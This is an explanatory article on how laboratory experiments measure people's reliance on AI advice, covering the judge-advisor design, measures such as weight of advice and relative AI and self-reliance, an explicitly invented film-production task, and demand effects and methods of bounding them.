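# Artificial laboratory tasks in research on human reliance on AI: demand effects and missing stakes

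## How reliance on AI is measured in the laboratory

In research on decision-making, reliance on artificial intelligence (AI) means acting on an AI system's advice, as when a doctor changes a diagnosis after reading a model's output. This behavior differs from trust, an attitude that researchers usually measure with a questionnaire, and either can occur without the other. *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a bank customer who distrusts the adviser but still decides that following the advice is the best option.

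AI advice is sometimes wrong, so more reliance is not always better. Overreliance means following wrong advice, and underreliance means rejecting right advice. Both are hard to observe at work. Hospital records may show what a doctor decided but seldom what the doctor would have decided without the model, and the right answer may not be known for months, if ever. Much of what researchers know about reliance therefore comes from short experiments in which participants play a role or judge unfamiliar material, receive advice that the researcher has arranged, and lose little or nothing if they decide badly. Researchers disagree about whether such experiments are a good guide to reliance at work, and the disagreement is largely about details of procedure and arithmetic.

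### Decide, see the advice, decide again

In the usual design, a participant decides a case alone, then sees the AI's advice and either keeps or changes the first decision. Psychologists developed this procedure, called the "judge-advisor system", for human advisers. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of AI advice in pathology, credits it to Sniezek and Buckley (1995). *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments and found that participants decided before seeing the advice in 20 of them.

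Researchers record the participant's first decision so that, when the AI's advice and the final decision are both right, they can tell whether the advice changed the participant's answer or merely matched what the participant already thought. Schemmer and colleagues add that it matters ethically whether bad advice turned a right decision into a wrong one or the person would have been wrong anyway.

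Their own experiment is a good example of what participants go through. They recruited 200 people through Prolific, an online platform for paid study participants, and asked them to sort hotel reviews into genuine and fake. After an attention check, which asked the colour of grass, and an introduction, participants practised on two reviews with feedback, then judged 16 without it. For each of the 16, they read the text, classified it, rated their confidence, saw the AI's verdict and could revise both the choice and the rating. They then answered questions about trust and demographics. Each participant earned €5.83, plus 12 cents for every correct decision.

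The AI in this experiment was a real classifier with an accuracy of 86%, but the researchers picked the reviews participants saw so that it was right on eight and wrong on eight. This is sensible given the purpose, since a system that errs once in fifty cases would yield almost no data on how people handle errors. But it means that researchers choose the error rate participants face.

Other studies use variations of the same basic procedure. *More Isn't Always Better* (2026) puts a comprehension quiz and three training tasks before 50 decisions made with advice. In *The Social Intelligence Reliance Halo*, participants say which of two countries has the larger population, and the "AI" then always recommends the other country. This design is efficient because every trial produces a disagreement. But the advice is right exactly when the participant was wrong, so the study cannot show whether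 people respond to an AI's accuracy, a limit noted in the paper.

The main alternative is to show the advice together with the case. *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching* reports three experiments that compare the two arrangements, with participants judging whether a pair of photographs shows one person or two. In one experiment, the delayed advice appeared only if the AI disagreed with the participant's first decision. Showing the advice immediately is probably closer to how a lot of real software works, since the recommendation is on the screen before the user has formed a view, but it leaves researchers with no record of what the person would have decided alone.

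### The film-production task

The film-production task is an invented example that makes the measures and the objections easier to follow. Its numbers are also invented, and no published study appears to have run the task.

A participant plays the producer of an invented film and makes 12 decisions, each between two options, such as which actor to cast, which town to shoot in, and whether to film the crowd scenes in the first week or the last. A briefing gives figures on both options, including fees, travel costs and available days. The participant chooses, sees a recommendation from an "AI assistant", and may then revise the choice. The AI is simulated, and the researcher wrote all its recommendations in advance. Eight are right and four are wrong. For the four wrong ones, the researcher altered the figures in the briefing so that they point to the worse option, and the recommendation follows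 them. The participant reads the same altered figures and has nothing to check them against.

Participants receive the same payment whatever they choose, and nobody makes the film. A randomly chosen half see a label beside each recommendation warning that the assistant can make mistakes. Participants without the label follow the wrong advice 60% of the time, or 2.4 times out of four on average, and those with it do so 45% of the time. These two percentages are levels, and the difference of 15 percentage points between them is the treatment effect of the label. A task can produce badly wrong levels and still give a roughly correct difference.

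Real studies come close to most of this. For *The Positive Effects of Employee AI Dependence on Voice Behavior*, researchers asked participants to imagine that they were management consultants advising a new lemonade business, and an algorithm gave one group recommendations about sugar, lemon and colour. In *Raising the Stakes* (Johnson, 2026), participants diagnosed an invented bone disease in invented creatures made of blocks. *The Reel Deal* does concern the film industry, but its 500 participants judged film pitches, some of them AI-generated, and the task did not involve taking advice. The 60% figure is plausible. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), participants overrode wrong AI advice in 40.0% of trials without explanations and 37.7% of trials with them.

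### Turning choices into measures

When the decision is a number, the standard measure is the weight of advice, which *Stuck on Suggestions* attributes to Harvey and Fischer:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate)

The producer might also have to estimate how long the shoot will take. The first guess is 40 days, the assistant recommends 60, and the producer settles on 45. The weight of advice is the 5-day change divided by the 20-day gap between the first guess and the recommendation, or 0.25. A value of 0 means that the participant kept the first guess, and 1 means that the participant adopted the advice.

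*Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026) connects this ratio to what the person seems to believe about the adviser. If people weight two estimates in proportion to how precise they think each is, the weight of advice equals r ÷ (1 + r), where r is the perceived precision of the advice divided by that of the first estimate. A weight of 0.5 gives r = 1, meaning the person treats the advice as equal in precision to their own estimate. The producer's 0.25 gives r = 1/3. *Stuck on Suggestions* cites 0.5 as the generally rational weight for advice that is well-intentioned and independent of one's own estimate, which makes sense only if the two estimates are about equally good.

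The ratio is unreliable when the advice is close to the first estimate. A producer who first estimates 58 days, sees a recommendation of 60 and settles on 64 gets a weight of 3, despite revising by only six days. If the first estimate had been 60, the formula would divide by zero.

For choices between options, as in the film-production task, researchers count cases instead. Here is one constructed participant:

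| Advice | First choice | Number of decisions | Final choice follows the advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 4 | 4 |
| Right | Wrong | 4 | 1 |
| Wrong | Right | 3 | 1 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 1 | 1 |

The simplest measures are error rates. Johnson defines overreliance as the share of wrong final decisions among the cases where the AI was wrong, and underreliance as the share of wrong final decisions among the cases where it was right. With only two options, being wrong after wrong advice is the same thing as following it, so:

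overreliance = wrong advice followed ÷ all wrong advice

underreliance = right advice rejected ÷ all right advice

The participant in the table followed two of the four wrong recommendations, an overreliance of 50%, and rejected three of the eight right ones, an underreliance of 37.5%.

One of those two overreliance cases looks odd on inspection. In the last row the participant had already picked the worse option before any advice appeared. The assistant agreed, and the participant stayed put. It is not clear that the advice did anything. Schemmer and colleagues therefore drop every case in which the first decision and the advice coincide, and compute two ratios from what remains:

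relative AI reliance (RAIR) = cases with a wrong first decision, right advice and a right final decision ÷ all cases with a wrong first decision and right advice

relative self-reliance (RSR) = cases with a right first decision, wrong advice and a right final decision ÷ all cases with a right first decision and wrong advice

RAIR is the rate at which people correct a wrong first choice after good advice, and RSR is the rate at which they keep a right first choice after bad advice. Both run from 0 to 1, and a perfect judge of advice would score 1 on each. The participant in the table has a RAIR of 1/4 and an RSR of 2/3, and so usually kept first choices, whether right or wrong. This pattern would not show up in the participant's accuracy, which was seven out of 12 both before and after the advice.

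The ratios are now widely used. *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2024), for example, reproduces both definitions unchanged. They also require a lot of data. Only seven of the 12 decisions count here, and RSR is based on just three of them, so changing one of those three would move it by 33 percentage points. A single participant's score is therefore weak evidence of how that person relies on AI.

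Researchers need both ratios because an intervention can raise one by lowering the other. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) found that explanations containing examples raised RAIR compared with explanations that only pointed to features of the case, but lowered RSR by 1.0% to 24.6% (95% confidence interval) compared with no explanation. The examples seem to have made people more willing to follow the AI whether or not it was right. In the hotel-review experiment, highlighting the words that had most influenced the classifier's output raised RAIR from 29.59% to 38.87%, at the edge of statistical significance, while RSR went from 71.87% to 69.45%, a change well within chance. That looks more like a real but modest improvement. In the film-production task, the share of wrong advice that participants followed fell from 60% to 45% with the warning label,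 but this is an improvement only if they did not become equally wary of the eight right recommendations.

Readers who compare studies should check the denominators. Raees and Papangelis, in the appendix to their review, define overreliance as right first decisions changed to wrong ones, divided by all cases of initial disagreement. The participant in the table did that once in seven disagreements, so the same behaviour now comes out as 14% instead of 50%. (That appendix also prints the weight of advice upside down, and is not a good place to copy formulas from.)

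All the measures for choices assume that the true answer is the right standard. In *Underspecified Human Decision Experiments Considered Harmful*, Hullman, Kale and Hartline (2025) reject this assumption for studies meant to show that people's judgement is flawed. They give the example of a person who reads a weather forecast and takes an umbrella on a day that turns out dry, which was not a mistake if rain was likely enough. On their view, experimenters must compare participants with what a fully rational person could have concluded from the information in the study, including how the study scores decisions. Of 39 studies that reported shortcomings in people's AI-assisted decisions, they found only 10 that had given participants enough information to support such a claim.

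The film-production task does poorly by this standard, because participants who follow the wrong advice are following the figures in the briefing, which gives no sign that those figures are false. The 60% figure measures overreliance only as an error rate. It does not show that participants reasoned badly, and showing that users are gullible would take a different experiment.

### How typical the task is

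Raees and Papangelis searched two databases for peer-reviewed work from 2018 onwards, screened 729 results and kept the 22 studies that measured appropriate reliance through behaviour. The participants in 20 of these studies were lay people or crowd workers. Eleven papers list as a limitation that the participants were lay people and the tasks were unrelated to their expertise or interests. Seven studies (32%, though the review prints 33%) simulated the AI.

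With only 22 studies, each one accounts for about 4.5 percentage points. The selection excludes experiments that recorded only how often people agreed with the AI, and most of the studies come from conferences on human-computer interaction. The figure of eleven includes only studies in which the researchers acknowledged that the task was irrelevant. Other studies may have had irrelevant tasks without reporting it, so half is better read as a minimum than as an estimate.

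A broader review, *For Those About to Rely* (Schaschek, Spatscheck and Winkelmann, 2024), classified 55 experiments on AI reliance and found somewhat less artificiality. Nine used a simulated AI, about half the share in the other review, and eight had a hypothetical setting. The decision was low-stakes in 44 experiments, and participants received no feedback on their performance in 40. The film-production task is least typical in its flat pay. Of the 55 experiments, 24 paid for good performance, 10 paid regardless of performance, 16 offered no reward, and five offered a reward other than money. Still, more than half (31 of 55) gave participants no financial reason to get the answer right.

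Researchers choose artificial tasks for their experimental advantages. In *Towards a Science of Human-AI Decision Making*, Lai, Chen and colleagues (2021) list tasks that include choosing medicine for aliens and estimating the number of jellybeans in a picture. Participants need no medical training for the alien task and have no prior opinions about it that could distort the comparison. Lai and colleagues acknowledge these advantages but warn that the results may not carry over to real applications.

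### The argument against artificial tasks

Critics of artificial tasks often leave it at "unrealistic", which is not yet an objection. Physicists use frictionless planes. The serious version is an argument with steps:

1. Participants guess what the study is about.
2. They act on the guess.
3. Nothing in the task pulls the other way.
4. The measured quantity shifts as a result.
5. So the result is a poor guide to reliance at work.

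A participant who sees the same warning label twelve times in a row may well suspect that the study is about whether people heed warnings, and may reject a recommendation or two to be helpful. Psychologists call such cues demand characteristics. A working producer who turned down good advice for that reason would waste money and have to explain the decision, whereas the participant collects the same fee either way. If so, part of the fall from 60% to 45% would reflect participants' wish to be helpful.

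This account is plausible, but each of its premises is an empirical claim that needs its own evidence. Participants might not guess the study's purpose, might guess wrong, or might guess correctly and not change their behavior. How well the third premise holds varies from study to study. For example, 12 cents per correct hotel review is a small but real incentive. How far imagined consequences can substitute for real ones is a separate question, studied in the literature on hypothetical bias. Even if the first three premises hold, participants who guess differently may change their behavior in opposite directions, leaving the average unchanged.

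The four premises are also not enough to establish the conclusion, which depends on how large the shift is and whether it changes the difference between the groups or only their rates. If the cues in the film-production task lower the following of wrong advice by ten points in both groups, then 60% and 45% are both too low, but the difference of 15 points is still correct. If the label itself is the cue, the difference is biased too. A two-point shift in a 15-point effect would hardly matter to anyone deciding whether to add a label to a product.

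Methodologists distinguish between internal and external validity. Internal validity is the degree to which a study shows that its manipulation caused the observed difference. It depends mainly on random assignment, which Schemmer and colleagues say they used for this reason. If chance alone decides who sees the label, the two groups should not differ systematically in anything else. External validity is the degree to which a result holds for other people, tasks, systems and settings. Schemmer and colleagues acknowledge that their study's external validity may be limited, since crowd workers may not behave like professionals who screen reviews for a living.

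People usually criticize artificial tasks for limited external validity, and that is the right criticism of using lay participants and invented films. Participants guessing the study's purpose is a harder problem to deal with. If they reject advice because the label revealed what the study was about, then the label did cause the 15-point difference, as the random assignment suggests, but it did not make anyone more careful about AI. A researcher who concludes that the warning increased vigilance has then misread the experiment itself, whether or not its result would hold on film sets or in hospitals.

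## Demand effects: how guesses about a study change behaviour

Martin Orne (1962), in *On the social psychology of the psychological experiment*, gave the classic account of how participants guess at a study's purpose and act on the guess. He studied hypnosis at Harvard Medical School and wanted to know whether a hypnotist has more control over people than an ordinary experimenter. To test this, he needed a task that people who were not hypnotised would refuse or soon give up.

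Martin Orne looked for a task so tedious and pointless that participants would refuse it or soon quit, but he could not find one. In one attempt, participants got a stack of about 2,000 sheets of random digits and had to add up each pair of neighbouring numbers, which came to 224 additions a sheet. The experimenter took their watches, told them to keep working and said he would return eventually. He gave up after five and a half hours, before the participants did. In the next version, participants also got a pile of cards, each with an instruction to tear the finished sheet into at least 32 pieces and start another. They kept at that for several hours too, and explained afterwards that they had taken it for an endurance test or something similar. When casual acquaintances were asked to do five push-ups as a favour, they typically replied "Why?", whereas people who had first agreed to take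 part in an experiment replied "Where?"

These informal trials, with three or four people in a group, show obedience. For a demand effect, participants must also work out what the researcher hopes to find and help to bring it about. Orne explained this further step by volunteers' motives. He thought they put up with tedium because they believe in science and want the study to succeed, and he noted how often they ask at the end whether they have ruined the experiment. Volunteers with that attitude will look for hints, which Orne named "demand characteristics" and defined as "the totality of cues which convey an experimental hypothesis to the subject". He included campus rumours, the recruitment notice, the experimenter, the laboratory and the procedure itself. *The Game Within the Game*, a paper on studies of violent video games, reserves the term "demand effects" for the influence of these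 cues on responses. The distinction is useful because a study can contain many cues that don't affect responses.

Orne's better evidence comes from an experiment on sensory deprivation, a field in which volunteers spend hours cut off from most sights and sounds and report disturbing effects. He suspected that the release forms and the panic button caused much of this. So he left people for four hours in a well-lit room with comfortable chairs, ice water and a sandwich. One group had all the trappings of a deprivation study, including a red panic button. The 10 people in the control group had no button and knew they were controls. The groups differed in the direction Orne had predicted on 13 of 14 measures, and six of those differences were significant at a lenient 10% threshold. The combined result for all measures was p = .001. Both groups had the same room, so the trappings presumably caused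 the differences, though telling people they are controls is also a cue, one that suggests nothing unusual will happen.

### From cue to behaviour

A cue changes a result only if participants notice it, want to act on it and are able to.

Participants nearly always notice something. Saul Rosenzweig, a clinical psychologist, warned in 1933 that "everyone is a psychologist", and Rosnow and Rosenthal (1997), in *People studying people*, reprint his sketch of a participant's train of thought, which runs from what the experimenter is getting at to how loud his necktie is. It is less certain that participants notice the right thing. *A fragile effect* reports an experiment on whether vividly imagining future events makes people more willing to wait for a larger sum of money. When the researchers asked their 82 participants what the study had predicted, 15% named the right effect, another 22% thought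 the imagining would matter but not in the predicted direction, and 39% described the predictions wrongly. Only 12% of the sample both guessed the hypothesis and behaved accordingly. The researchers conclude that demand is an unlikely explanation for their results. That seems fair for the average result, but most of the people who guessed correctly (12% of the sample, out of 15%) did behave as predicted.

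Corneille and Lush, in *Sixty years after Orne's American Psychologist article*, distinguish participants who comply with the hypothesis they think is being tested from those who resist it, perhaps to assert their independence. When participants guess the wrong hypothesis, those who comply may work against the researcher's actual hypothesis, and those who resist may support it by accident.

Many people seem not to act on their guesses about what researchers expect. *No Evidence of Experimenter Demand Effects in Three Online Psychology Experiments* reports an experiment in which about 750 participants made a moral judgement about quitting a job. Some received a hint that the researchers expected most people to choose quitting, some received the opposite hint, and some received none. The hints changed what participants thought the researchers had predicted. Quitting was believed to be the predicted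 answer by 85% of the first group, 32% of the second and 61% of the third. But the participants' own judgements did not shift significantly. People may hold moral views more firmly than views on practical questions, such as where to shoot a crowd scene, so this does not settle whether such hints affect people's decisions to take advice from an AI.

The remaining condition is that participants must be able to produce the result they think the researcher wants. Orne wrote that the participant tries to validate the hypothesis only as far as he is able. Nobody can recall a forgotten word because a researcher would like them to, but following advice takes one click, so reliance is unusually easy for participants to change. Appropriate reliance is harder to fake, because a participant who wants to reject only the wrong recommendations has to know which ones are wrong. In the film-production task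 nobody can know, since the figures in the briefing support all 12 recommendations. A participant who wants to help the researcher can only reject more advice of every kind, including some of the eight right recommendations. A participant whom the label has made warier would do the same, so the researcher cannot distinguish the two from their choices.

A high rate of correct guessing need not ruin a study, because all three conditions must hold and their probabilities multiply. In an invented example, 40% of the participants who see the warning label guess that the study is about heeding warnings, half of these want to help, and each helper rejects one more of the four wrong recommendations than they otherwise would. One in four is 25 percentage points, so the demand effect is 0.4 × 0.5 × 25 = 5 points, a third of the 15-point difference between the groups. If another 10% of participants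 guess the purpose and, out of irritation, each follow one more wrong recommendation, the net effect falls to 2.5 points.

### Effects that look similar

Several other influences can distort a result in much the same way but require different precautions. A small change to the film-production task illustrates each one.

Experimenter expectancy occurs when a researcher expects a result and unwittingly behaves in a way that brings it about. The best-known case is Clever Hans, a horse that appeared to do arithmetic by tapping his hoof, until the German psychologist Oscar Pfungst investigated him in 1904 and found that he was responding to tiny movements by his questioners. His accuracy dropped when he wore blinders or when the questioner did not know the answer. Withholding information in this way would also work as a check in the film-production task if a research assistant sat beside each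 participant. An assistant who knows who has the warning label, and expects it to work, might shift in her chair whenever a labelled participant is about to accept bad advice. If the 15-point difference shrinks when she does not know who has the label, her behaviour was causing part of it. Participants who consciously read her movements as a hint are also responding to a demand characteristic, so the two categories overlap. Klein, Doyen and colleagues (2012), in *Low Hopes, High Expectations*, treat them as separate factors and found that method sections in two psychology journals contain very little information about either.

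Social desirability is the tendency to give answers that other people approve of, whatever the study is about. Suppose a questionnaire after the film-production task asks participants how many recommendations they checked against the briefing, and they report ten on average when the software recorded four. They don't need to guess the study's purpose to know that checking sounds better than not checking. *AI Recommendations and Non-instrumental Image Concerns* (Almog, 2025) cites work by Ling and Imas, who found that people under-report their use of AI for this kind of reason. Social desirability does not always go together with helping the researcher. Corneille and Lush describe an experiment by Nichols and Maner in which participants heard the hypothesis at the start, and those who scored high on social desirability were less likely to behave in line with it.

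Evaluation apprehension is worry about how one will come across personally. To isolate it, a researcher could describe the film-production task as a study of film budgets and tell participants that an experienced producer will assess each person's judgement. Some participants might then turn down good recommendations to look decisive, even though believing the study is about budgets gives them no reason to do so.

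Placebo effects are harder to separate from demand effects. In a placebo effect, a belief about the treatment changes what actually happens to the person. A researcher might tell half the participants that their assistant is a new version designed to make decisions less tiring, when everyone has the same assistant. It is a placebo effect if those participants really are less tired after 12 decisions, and a demand effect if they are just as tired as the others but tick "not tired" because they think the researcher would like that answer.

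Corneille and Lush argue that even this distinction is not clear-cut, because people who pick up on an expectation can produce the real experience without being aware of it. They cite a 1966 experiment in which participants had to say whether samples of water contained salt. All the samples were distilled water, but in follow-up interviews about 30% said they would testify at a murder trial that they had tasted salt. Those people do not seem to have been faking, so a researcher who looks only for deliberate faking would miss them.

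### When a computer runs the experiment

Most studies of reliance on AI run on a screen, with no researcher in the room and the same text for everyone. This removes most experimenter expectancy effects, but Iarygina, Hornbæk and Mottelson (2025), in *Demand characteristics in human–computer experiments*, set out to show that it does not remove demand effects. They also challenge the assumption that cues mainly distort questionnaire answers and leave objective measures such as performance unaffected.

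In their first study, on typing, they led participants to believe they were evaluating a research-based keyboard. This belief alone improved participants' performance and their ratings of the experience. A researcher who compared a "research-based" keyboard with an ordinary one, and told participants which was which, could easily credit the design with an improvement that came from the description.

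It is debatable whether this is a demand effect. Participants may have typed better because they wanted the researchers' keyboard to do well, or because they trusted it and relaxed, which would make it a placebo effect. Either way, in a study of AI advice, a sentence introducing the assistant as the product of recent research is part of the treatment, and if only one group reads it, the study no longer compares the assistants alone. The distinction does matter when applying the result. Real products also come with flattering descriptions, so a placebo effect might well persist outside the laboratory, whereas the wish to please a researcher would not.

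In their second study, Iarygina and colleagues examined the illusion of body ownership, the feeling some people get in virtual reality that a virtual body is their own. They ran the study as a thought experiment whose design revealed the hypothesis. Participants gave the predicted answers even when they had not experienced the illusion.

This is close to a check that Orne proposed, called the pre-experimental inquiry. The researcher explains the procedure to people who will not go through it, shows them the materials, and has them answer the final tests as though they had taken part. If their answers match those of the real participants, the real participants could also have guessed what to answer. Orne called this an approximation, not a proof, and the same caution applies here, because people can correctly predict real effects, such as the pain of a dentist's drill. The virtual-reality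 result does undermine the questionnaire as sole evidence, because if people can give the expected answers without experiencing the illusion, those answers cannot establish that it occurred.

### Which way the cues push

It is fairly obvious what a helpful participant would do in the keyboard study, but this is often unclear in studies of AI advice. Researchers study both overreliance and underreliance, so a participant who correctly guesses that the study is about reliance still has to guess whether the researcher hopes for more of it or less.

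| Feature of the study | What a participant may conclude | Likely push |
|---|---|---|
| The instructions praise the system or give a high accuracy figure | The researcher expects people to use it | Follow |
| The participant answers, sees the advice, then answers again | The researcher expects some answers to change | Follow |
| A label warns that the system makes mistakes | The study is about heeding warnings | Resist |
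| The system makes an obvious error early on | The study is about catching errors | Resist |
| The instructions stress the participant's own judgement | Leaning on the AI counts as failing | Resist |

The standard procedure for measuring reliance gives participants a second chance to answer after they see the AI's advice. Orne remarked that when a test is given twice with a treatment in between, even the dullest student realises that the experimenter expects a change. On that reasoning, the procedure encourages the reliance it is meant to measure. But a participant could equally take the second question as a test of whether they will hold firm, and so keep their first answer.

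Many studies contain cues of both kinds. Almog's instructions gave the AI's accuracy as 85% and added that it could miss some easy images. *How emotional response styles of generative AI companions shape adaptive emotion regulation* describes an experiment in which the messages varied in their wording about the user's own capacity and about returning to the AI. Participants then answered questions on closely related topics, including their intention to rely on the AI. The paper acknowledges that their answers may partly have echoed the wording they had just read. When the researchers removed the questionnaire items closest to the messages, the differences between the groups shrank.

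A favourable description does not always raise reliance, either. Kornowicz and Thommes (2024), in *Algorithm, Expert, or Both?*, let 109 people choose how the developers of an advisory model should pick the information it uses. A combination of human experts and an algorithm was the most popular choice, and the algorithm alone was the least popular. Another 107 people got one of the three versions at random, and they relied on all three about equally. These participants earned 20 pence for every correct decision, which may have made them focus more on deciding correctly than on how the model was developed.

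Cues may also backfire. Orne suspected that the strongest cues convey a study's purpose without being obvious. He thought that once participants become fully conscious of what the experimenter expects, they may try so hard to be honest that they bias the result the opposite way. A warning label that appears 12 times in a row is obvious, so it might have this effect. *A meta-analysis of the impact and heterogeneity of explicit demand characteristics*, which covers 52 studies, found that such cues push people towards the hypothesis on average but sometimes away from it.

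Opposing cues may cancel out in one group's result but still bias the measured difference between groups. Suppose that the second chance to answer makes participants in both groups of the film-production task follow wrong advice five percentage points more often, and that the label, purely by hinting at the study's purpose, makes those who see it follow wrong advice five points less often. Without any demand effects, participants would have followed 55% of the wrong advice with no label and 45% with the label. The researcher records 60% and 45%, and so reports an effect of 15 points when the label's true effect is 10.

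### When someone reviews how people use AI

Almog's own experiment shows how hard it can be to tell whether a result is a demand effect. He recruited 220 people in the United States through Prolific and gave them 50 blurred images to sort into 16 categories, such as bear, bicycle and oven. After each choice they saw the AI's answer and, if it differed from theirs, could switch to it. They received $7 for taking part and another $5 if their final answer for one randomly chosen image was correct.

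All participants knew from the start that the study would end with a video call of a minute or two, in which a researcher would tell them whether they had won the bonus. For a random half, the instructions added that the researcher would also review how often they had switched to the AI's answer and compare this with the average participant. Nothing else differed between the two groups, and the review did not affect pay.

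Participants who expected the review switched to the AI's answer less often than the other group, which switched on 44% of all images. The difference was 4.5 percentage points. On images where participants disagreed with the AI, it was 6.9 points, from a base of 79%. The two groups' first answers were about equally accurate, but final accuracy was 78.2% among those who expected the review and 80.9% in the other group. The 4.5-point difference is roughly two switches per person over 50 images, and these figures suggest that more than half of the missed switches would have corrected a wrong answer. The prospect of a review therefore increased underreliance.

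This is arguably a demand effect. The instructions told these participants exactly which behaviour the researcher was measuring, and they then behaved as he had predicted. Payment for accuracy did little to discourage this, since reducing the chance of winning $5 by 2.7 percentage points costs a participant less than 14 cents on average.

There is also a decent case that participants were acting out of concern for their image. The instructions used neutral language and gave no hint that using the AI less was better. Of the participants who expected a review, 42 of 110 said they felt uncomfortable about the call, compared with 27 of 110 in the other group, and fewer strongly agreed that they had made good use of the AI (38 against 55). They seem more like people who feel watched than people who are pleased to be helping. The effect also came almost entirely from participants who were not white,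 and it is not obvious why guesses about the hypothesis would differ between white participants and others. But this analysis was exploratory and included only about 40 participants who were not white in each group, so the result could easily fail to replicate.

Almog's answer draws on a distinction by the economist Daniel Zizzo between cues about what a task is for and social pressure from the experimenter as an authority. He accepts that his result may be a demand effect of the social-pressure kind, but says this does not undermine the experiment, because he set out to study how people respond to being observed. This is a convincing defence of the claim that observation lowered AI use, but it is less convincing about the reason. The same 4.5-point effect would have appeared whether participants disliked the thought of looking dependent on a machine or guessed that the researcher favoured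 independence and tried to please him.

The reason matters when applying the result to a workplace, where people may want to impress others but have no researcher to please. Almog expects the effect to be stronger there, because people have ongoing relationships with their colleagues and clients, have more to lose by looking bad to them than to a stranger on a video call, and do many tasks that reflect on their ability more than sorting blurred images does. However, the direction of the effect may differ at work. Almog notes that a worker who rarely follows AI advice can look resistant to new technology, and he cites a study of child protection workers whose managers encouraged them to consult an algorithm, and who made better decisions with it. Where managers encourage the use of AI, workers' concern for their image could well increase reliance.

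Some effects of being watched also occur outside the laboratory. A working producer whose studio can look up every recommendation she overrode has a reason to think about how her choices will look. The anonymous participant in the film-production task has hardly any such reason, and a researcher who removes every sign of an observer to prevent demand effects will remove that reason too.

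## Measuring the size of demand effects

Researchers cannot subtract the demand effect from a result, because they cannot observe how participants would have behaved if they had formed no view of what the researcher wanted. De Quidt, Haushofer and Roth (2018), in *Measuring and Bounding Experimenter Demand*, put limits on the effect by deliberately exaggerating it. They tell some participants that they expect a high response and others that they expect a low one. If these announcements are stronger than the hints already in the study, average behaviour without a demand effect must lie between the averages of the two groups.

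### Bounds for the film-production task

In the film-production task, a researcher could add a sentence to some participants' instructions, stating that she expects people who read them to follow the assistant's recommendations more than they normally would. Other participants would read that she expects people to follow them less. Suppose that participants then follow wrong advice at these rates:

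| Added sentence | No warning label | Warning label |
|---|---|---|
| Expects people to follow more | 68% | 52% |
| None (the original study) | 60% | 45% |
| Expects people to follow less | 54% | 38% |

Let a be the average without any demand effect, a⁺ the average with the cue to follow, and a⁻ the average with the cue to resist. The bounds on the mean are:

a⁻ ≤ a ≤ a⁺

Without the label, people who weren't trying to please the researcher would therefore follow between 54% and 68% of the wrong advice. The original 60% could be up to six points too high or eight points too low.

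For the effect of the label, the researcher combines the four cued averages in the two most extreme ways:

lower bound = a⁻(label) − a⁺(no label) = 38 − 68 = −30

upper bound = a⁺(label) − a⁻(no label) = 52 − 54 = −2

In the study, the label reduced how often participants followed wrong advice by 15 points, but its true effect is a reduction of somewhere between 2 and 30 points. Critics of the task would point to the 2-point figure. That is the true reduction if hints in the original study raised the rate of following wrong advice by six points among participants without the label and lowered it by seven points among those with it.

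The interval is 28 points wide because it adds the two 14-point gaps between the cued groups, so a treatment effect is harder to estimate precisely than a mean. Sampling error widens the interval further. With 200 participants in each group, and treating each person's four decisions on wrong advice as independent coin tosses, the standard error of the −2 is about 2.5 points. Given that error, the researcher could not rule out that the label has no effect.

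Demand is a much smaller problem if it pushes both conditions the same way. The difference between the two groups with the cue to follow is 52 − 68 = −16, and the difference between the two with the cue to resist is 38 − 54 = −16, so both ends of the range are almost the same as the original result.

### Results from eleven standard tasks

In 2016 and 2017, de Quidt and colleagues ran seven online experiments with about 19,000 participants. About 16,000 came from Amazon Mechanical Turk (MTurk), a marketplace for small paid jobs, and the rest from a panel representative of the US population. Each participant did one of eleven common economics tasks, such as dividing a dollar with a stranger, investing it in a risky project, or pressing two keys alternately for ten minutes.

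The researchers used cues of two strengths. The weak cue stated an expectation, for example that participants who saw the instructions would invest more than they normally would. The strong cue asked for help, beginning "You will do us a favor if you". The roundabout wording of the weak cue avoids deceiving participants, because the researchers did expect people to invest more after reading it.

The table shows the gap between the groups that received opposite cues, measured in standard deviations so that different tasks can be compared. All the participants came from MTurk, and they made decisions with real money in every task except the unpaid version of the key-pressing task.

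| Task | Weak cues | Strong cues |
|---|---|---|
| Average of all eleven | 0.13 | 0.60 |
| Pressing keys, no extra pay | −0.06 | 0.78 |
| Pressing keys, 1 cent per 100 points | 0.08 | 0.23 |
| Investing, odds stated | 0.16 | 0.53 |
| Investing, odds not stated | 0.17 | 0.46 |
| Dividing a dollar (dictator game) | 0.24 | 0.69 |
| Returning money to someone who sent it (trust game) | 0.29 | 1.06 |

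The gap was statistically significant in all eleven tasks with strong cues, but in only three with weak cues. People evidently can change their behaviour to suit a researcher, and many do when she asks for a favour, but simply telling them what she expects has much less effect.

The bounds can also be applied to treatment effects. In the key-pressing task, paying 1 cent per 100 points raised the average score by 541 points. The true effect was bounded between 530 and 588 points using the weak cues, and between 177 and 949 using the strong cues. Even the wider interval excludes zero, so demand effects cannot explain away the finding that people work harder for money. From the strong cues, de Quidt and colleagues estimate that participants valued pleasing the researcher at about 0.2 cents per 100 points, a fifth of the pay rate.

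The 14-point gaps in the film-production task look large when measured in standard deviations. If each participant's four decisions on wrong advice are again like coin tosses, the standard deviation across participants is 25 points, so 14 points is 0.56 standard deviations, close to the average for strong cues. Gaps the size of the weak-cue average would be about three points, and the bounds on the label's effect would then be roughly −19 and −13 points. With gaps that small, a researcher would have little reason to worry about demand.

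### What each assumption buys

The method depends on several assumptions, and some are much easier to defend than others.

Monotonicity is the assumption that a cue to follow does not reduce following and a cue to resist does not increase it. A researcher can check whether this holds on average by including a group with no cue. In the film-production task, that group's 60% lies between the 54% and 68% of the groups with cues. Monotonicity would fail if enough participants did the opposite of what the researcher wanted. De Quidt and colleagues measured how common such people are by having 999 participants do a task twice, the second time with a strong cue. About 65% moved in the requested direction, 30% did not move, and 5% moved the other way.

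Monotonicity shows that the cues work, but the bounds also require the cues to outweigh whatever participants had already inferred. This bounding assumption can't be tested directly, because nobody observes how participants would behave if they had no wish to please the researcher. In the model behind the method, participants weigh that wish against their own payoff. If they do want to please her, the assumption holds when the added sentence is at least as informative about her aims as the rest of the study. Suppose that people with no wish to please would follow 50% of the wrong advice, and that the second chance to answer raises this to 60%. If the cue to resist lowers it only to 54%, the true value lies outside the bounds. A stronger cue would fix the problem but would also widen the interval.

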